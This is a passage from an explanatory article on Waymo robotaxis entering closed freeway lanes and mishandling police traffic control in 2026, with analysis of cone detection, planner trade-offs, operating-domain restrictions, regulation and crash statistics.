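In the best-known incursion, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter dates it to 5 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week. These are therefore probably the three cars listed in the recall report for 9 November, which would put the incursion three days after Waymo's latest update. Potter and Rivers agree that the next incident came a day later, when a Waymo car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before an officer blocked its way.

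California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesman Jonathan Groveman told KQED that Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban applies to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing. Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel. The company then suspended driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other areas where it had offered them, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

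One of the two November recalls concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. According to Rivers, Waymo's only remedy as of 30 November was to keep its cars off freeways.

### Gaps between the cones

A detector can easily recognise a traffic cone, but recognising a closed lane is harder because it depends on how the cones are arranged. American guidelines allow the spacing along a closed lane, in feet, to be up to twice the speed limit in mph, so cones on a 65 mph freeway can stand 130 feet (40 metres) apart. A car two metres wide fits easily between them, and a planner that checks only for free space will treat the lane as open. Human drivers don't cross the row because they know it is there to close the lane.

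Developers can program a similar rule. The software links any two cones that are less than a set distance apart and treats the line between them as a barrier. If the cones are 40 metres apart, a limit of 50 metres closes the row, but one missed cone leaves an 80-metre gap and opens it again. If the detector finds each cone 98 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that it misses at least one in a row of ten is

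1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 percent

A limit of 90 metres would bridge the gap, but it would also connect unrelated cones, such as the last one of a closure and one beside a broken-down car. Combining several images reduces the number of missed cones, but it helps less when spray or darkness hides the same cone in all of them.

A vehicle may enter a closed lane even when its software recognises the closure. Waymo said that in the May incursions the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Many planners compare paths by adding up penalties. Suppose that entering a closed lane adds 50 points and staying beside a merging truck adds 80. The planner then chooses the closed lane even though the software has identified it correctly.

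A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, Elliot Slade, gave a description that fits this explanation: "The Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge" (The Washington Times, 2026). Raising the penalty for the closed lane to 500 points would change the decision in the example, but the car might then stay in its lane when the closed one offered the only escape from a crash. The right penalty depends on whether people are working in the closed lane, and at night the car may not be able to see far enough to tell.

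In Phoenix, written signs marked the closure, but the cars did not recognise them. A system that can read such a sign still has to decide whether to trust it over its map. It should normally follow the sign, but crews sometimes leave signs up after the work is finished.

### Instructions from people

The police on Interstate 280 were carrying out a traffic break, in which a patrol car turns on its emergency lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for example while a crew removes debris ahead. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California, but when Hogan first encountered one, it seemed clear that the officer did not want drivers to pass, so Hogan slowed down and stayed behind.

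A perception system regularly encounters the separate parts of a traffic break. A slow vehicle ahead and, at times, a free lane beside it normally make overtaking reasonable. Recognising the traffic break requires observing several seconds of movement, so it belongs to the scenario level of Breitenstein and colleagues' taxonomy, in theory the hardest to detect. A simple rule might still handle it, such as refusing to overtake any vehicle that has flashing emergency lights and is moving from lane to lane. If the rule is wrong, the passengers lose a few minutes, so the rule is worth adopting even on little evidence.

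The other November recall concerns intersections where someone directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer, then had its view of the officer temporarily blocked. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

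An officer's order to stop still applies while a passing bus hides the officer. Software that processes each image separately loses the order once the officer is out of view, much as the detectors in the flashing-light experiments lost a parked car. The car therefore has to remember the order until the officer gives a new one or has clearly left. It is hard to choose how long the car should wait, because a car that obeys an outdated order can block the intersection.

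Waymo's cars had made a similar error with school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped or began to stop for buses with flashing red lights, but in some cases drove on before the lights went off. Waymo updated the software in late 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, because cars had continued to pass stopped school buses. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after the update.

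Obeying an officer can also be risky when other drivers are following the traffic lights. In Los Angeles in January 2026, a Waymo car slowed at a green light for an officer standing partly in the road and was involved in a collision with an SUV, according to a crash report filed with NHTSA. A second report to NHTSA describes a crash in Austin in May, when another Waymo car stopped at an intersection where police were directing traffic, then drove in after the cross traffic cleared and collided with a passenger car. A gap in traffic is normally a good reason to go, but an officer may be holding it open for someone else. It is unclear whether the Austin crash was the one that led to the recall.

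Hogan also points out that the person waving cars through a red light may not be a police officer, and that an officer's detour may lead onto a highway where the robotaxi is not allowed to drive. In the second case, the car can't both follow the officer's directions and stay within its operational design domain.

### What a restriction can exclude

Waymo responded to the flood and the closed lanes by narrowing its cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are designed to drive. This works best if someone knows about the hazard before a car reaches it.

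| Situation | Who knows in advance | Possible restriction | What the car must still handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood after a storm | Forecasters, often hours ahead | Avoid fast or flood-prone roads | Storms that the forecast misses |
| Planned roadworks | The road agency, days ahead | Remove the closed section from the map | Crews that start early or close a different lane |
| Burst water main or crash | Nobody at first | Warn nearby cars | The hazard itself, if the car is among the first to arrive |
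| Police traffic break | The police, shortly before | Stay off freeways | Nothing, as long as the car stays off them |
| Officer directing traffic | The police, if they planned it | Avoid the area around an event | Officers at unplanned incidents |

A restriction is also more reliable if the car can apply it without recognising the hazard. A ban on entering construction zones fails when the software does not recognise one, whereas a ban on all freeways requires only a map and the car's position. However, the freeway ban also rules out the many freeway miles without roadworks.

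Waymo's cars still drive on city streets, where roadworks and police officers are at least as common as on freeways. A confused car can usually stop on a city street and contact a remote agent for help, but stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous. A car also has 3.4 times as much kinetic energy at 65 mph as at 35 mph.

### What the rules require

California already requires a company deploying driverless cars to describe their operational design domain and certify that they can't drive themselves outside it. The company must also list common conditions that the cars can't handle reliably, such as fog or construction zones, and explain how they reach safety when they encounter one. Waymo describes its domain in a statement and a map, and the DMV approved an amended version in November 2025.

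After the November incidents, the DMV required Waymo to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before the cars can return to freeways. Potter reports that the department has given no date for a decision.

Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, emergency officials can send a company an electronic message that marks an area as closed, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. The message provides some of the information that cars can't get from their own sensors. This would help with a flood or a large fire, but it is too slow for a traffic break, because a car at 65 mph covers 3.5 km in two minutes.

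The United Nations published guidelines in 2024 as a basis for its regulation on automated driving systems. Under these guidelines, a system should recognise the conditions and limits of its domain, and reach a minimal risk condition by itself if nobody can take over. The manufacturer supports these claims with a safety case and monitors its vehicles after release. Recognising conditions and limits would not have been enough for the San Antonio car, which had detected the water. The requirement to reach a minimal risk condition would have mattered more, provided that the safety case examined what the car does when it is unsure how deep the water is.

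### What the average crash rate leaves out

Waymo's overall record looks much better than these incidents suggest. According to company figures reported by Potter, its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes in their driverless miles than human drivers do. Waymo called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents".

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo described the method in a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles. They counted Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, they used police records and traffic estimates from the same areas. They adjusted the human rate to reflect where Waymo's cars drove most and to account for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

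This comparison is reasonable, but serious crashes are so rare that its margin of error is wide. If human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had two, the reduction would be 95 percent. But two crashes are statistically compatible with a long-run average of 0.24 to 7.2, so the true reduction could be between 82 and 99 percent, which is a large improvement even at the low end.

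The result is harder to apply to freeways. The 2025 study covered only surface streets, and later totals probably include few freeway miles because public rides there began in November 2025. Crash statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash. Waymo's crash rate therefore excludes the 11 incursions in October and November, as well as cases where a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child.

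A serious hazard can therefore have almost no effect on the average crash rate. In early 2026, Waymo's fleet was driving about four million miles a week, or 23 million in 40 days. If it drove at least that much in the autumn, the 11 incursions amount to at most one every two million miles. If one incursion in 100 seriously injured a road worker, that would add one serious crash per 200 million miles. If human drivers had 40 serious crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars had two, the extra crash would mean Waymo's cars had 92.5 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers instead of 95 percent fewer, but road workers would bear almost all of the added risk.

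Nobody knows whether one injury per 100 incursions is realistic. From eleven incursions without an injury, we can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about one in four would cause an injury. The incursions also come in groups, with seven cars making the error on one night in May. Human drivers stray into work zones too, often because they are drunk or distracted, so a fair comparison would need the number of entries per closure passed for both human drivers and robotaxis.

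The average is the better guide to whether Waymo's service as a whole prevents injuries, and the evidence that it does is strong on city streets, but the average is a poor basis for deciding whether the cars should drive past road crews at 65 mph. Keeping them off freeways also has a downside, because some passengers will travel with human drivers instead and others will take longer routes through intersections. That is acceptable for a few months if Waymo uses the time to measure the error directly.

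Its supervised test cars could supply the evidence. If they encountered 3,000 closures without entering any, the rule of three would give 95 percent confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. The closures would all have to be different, because cars with the same software are likely to make the same decision at the same row of cones.
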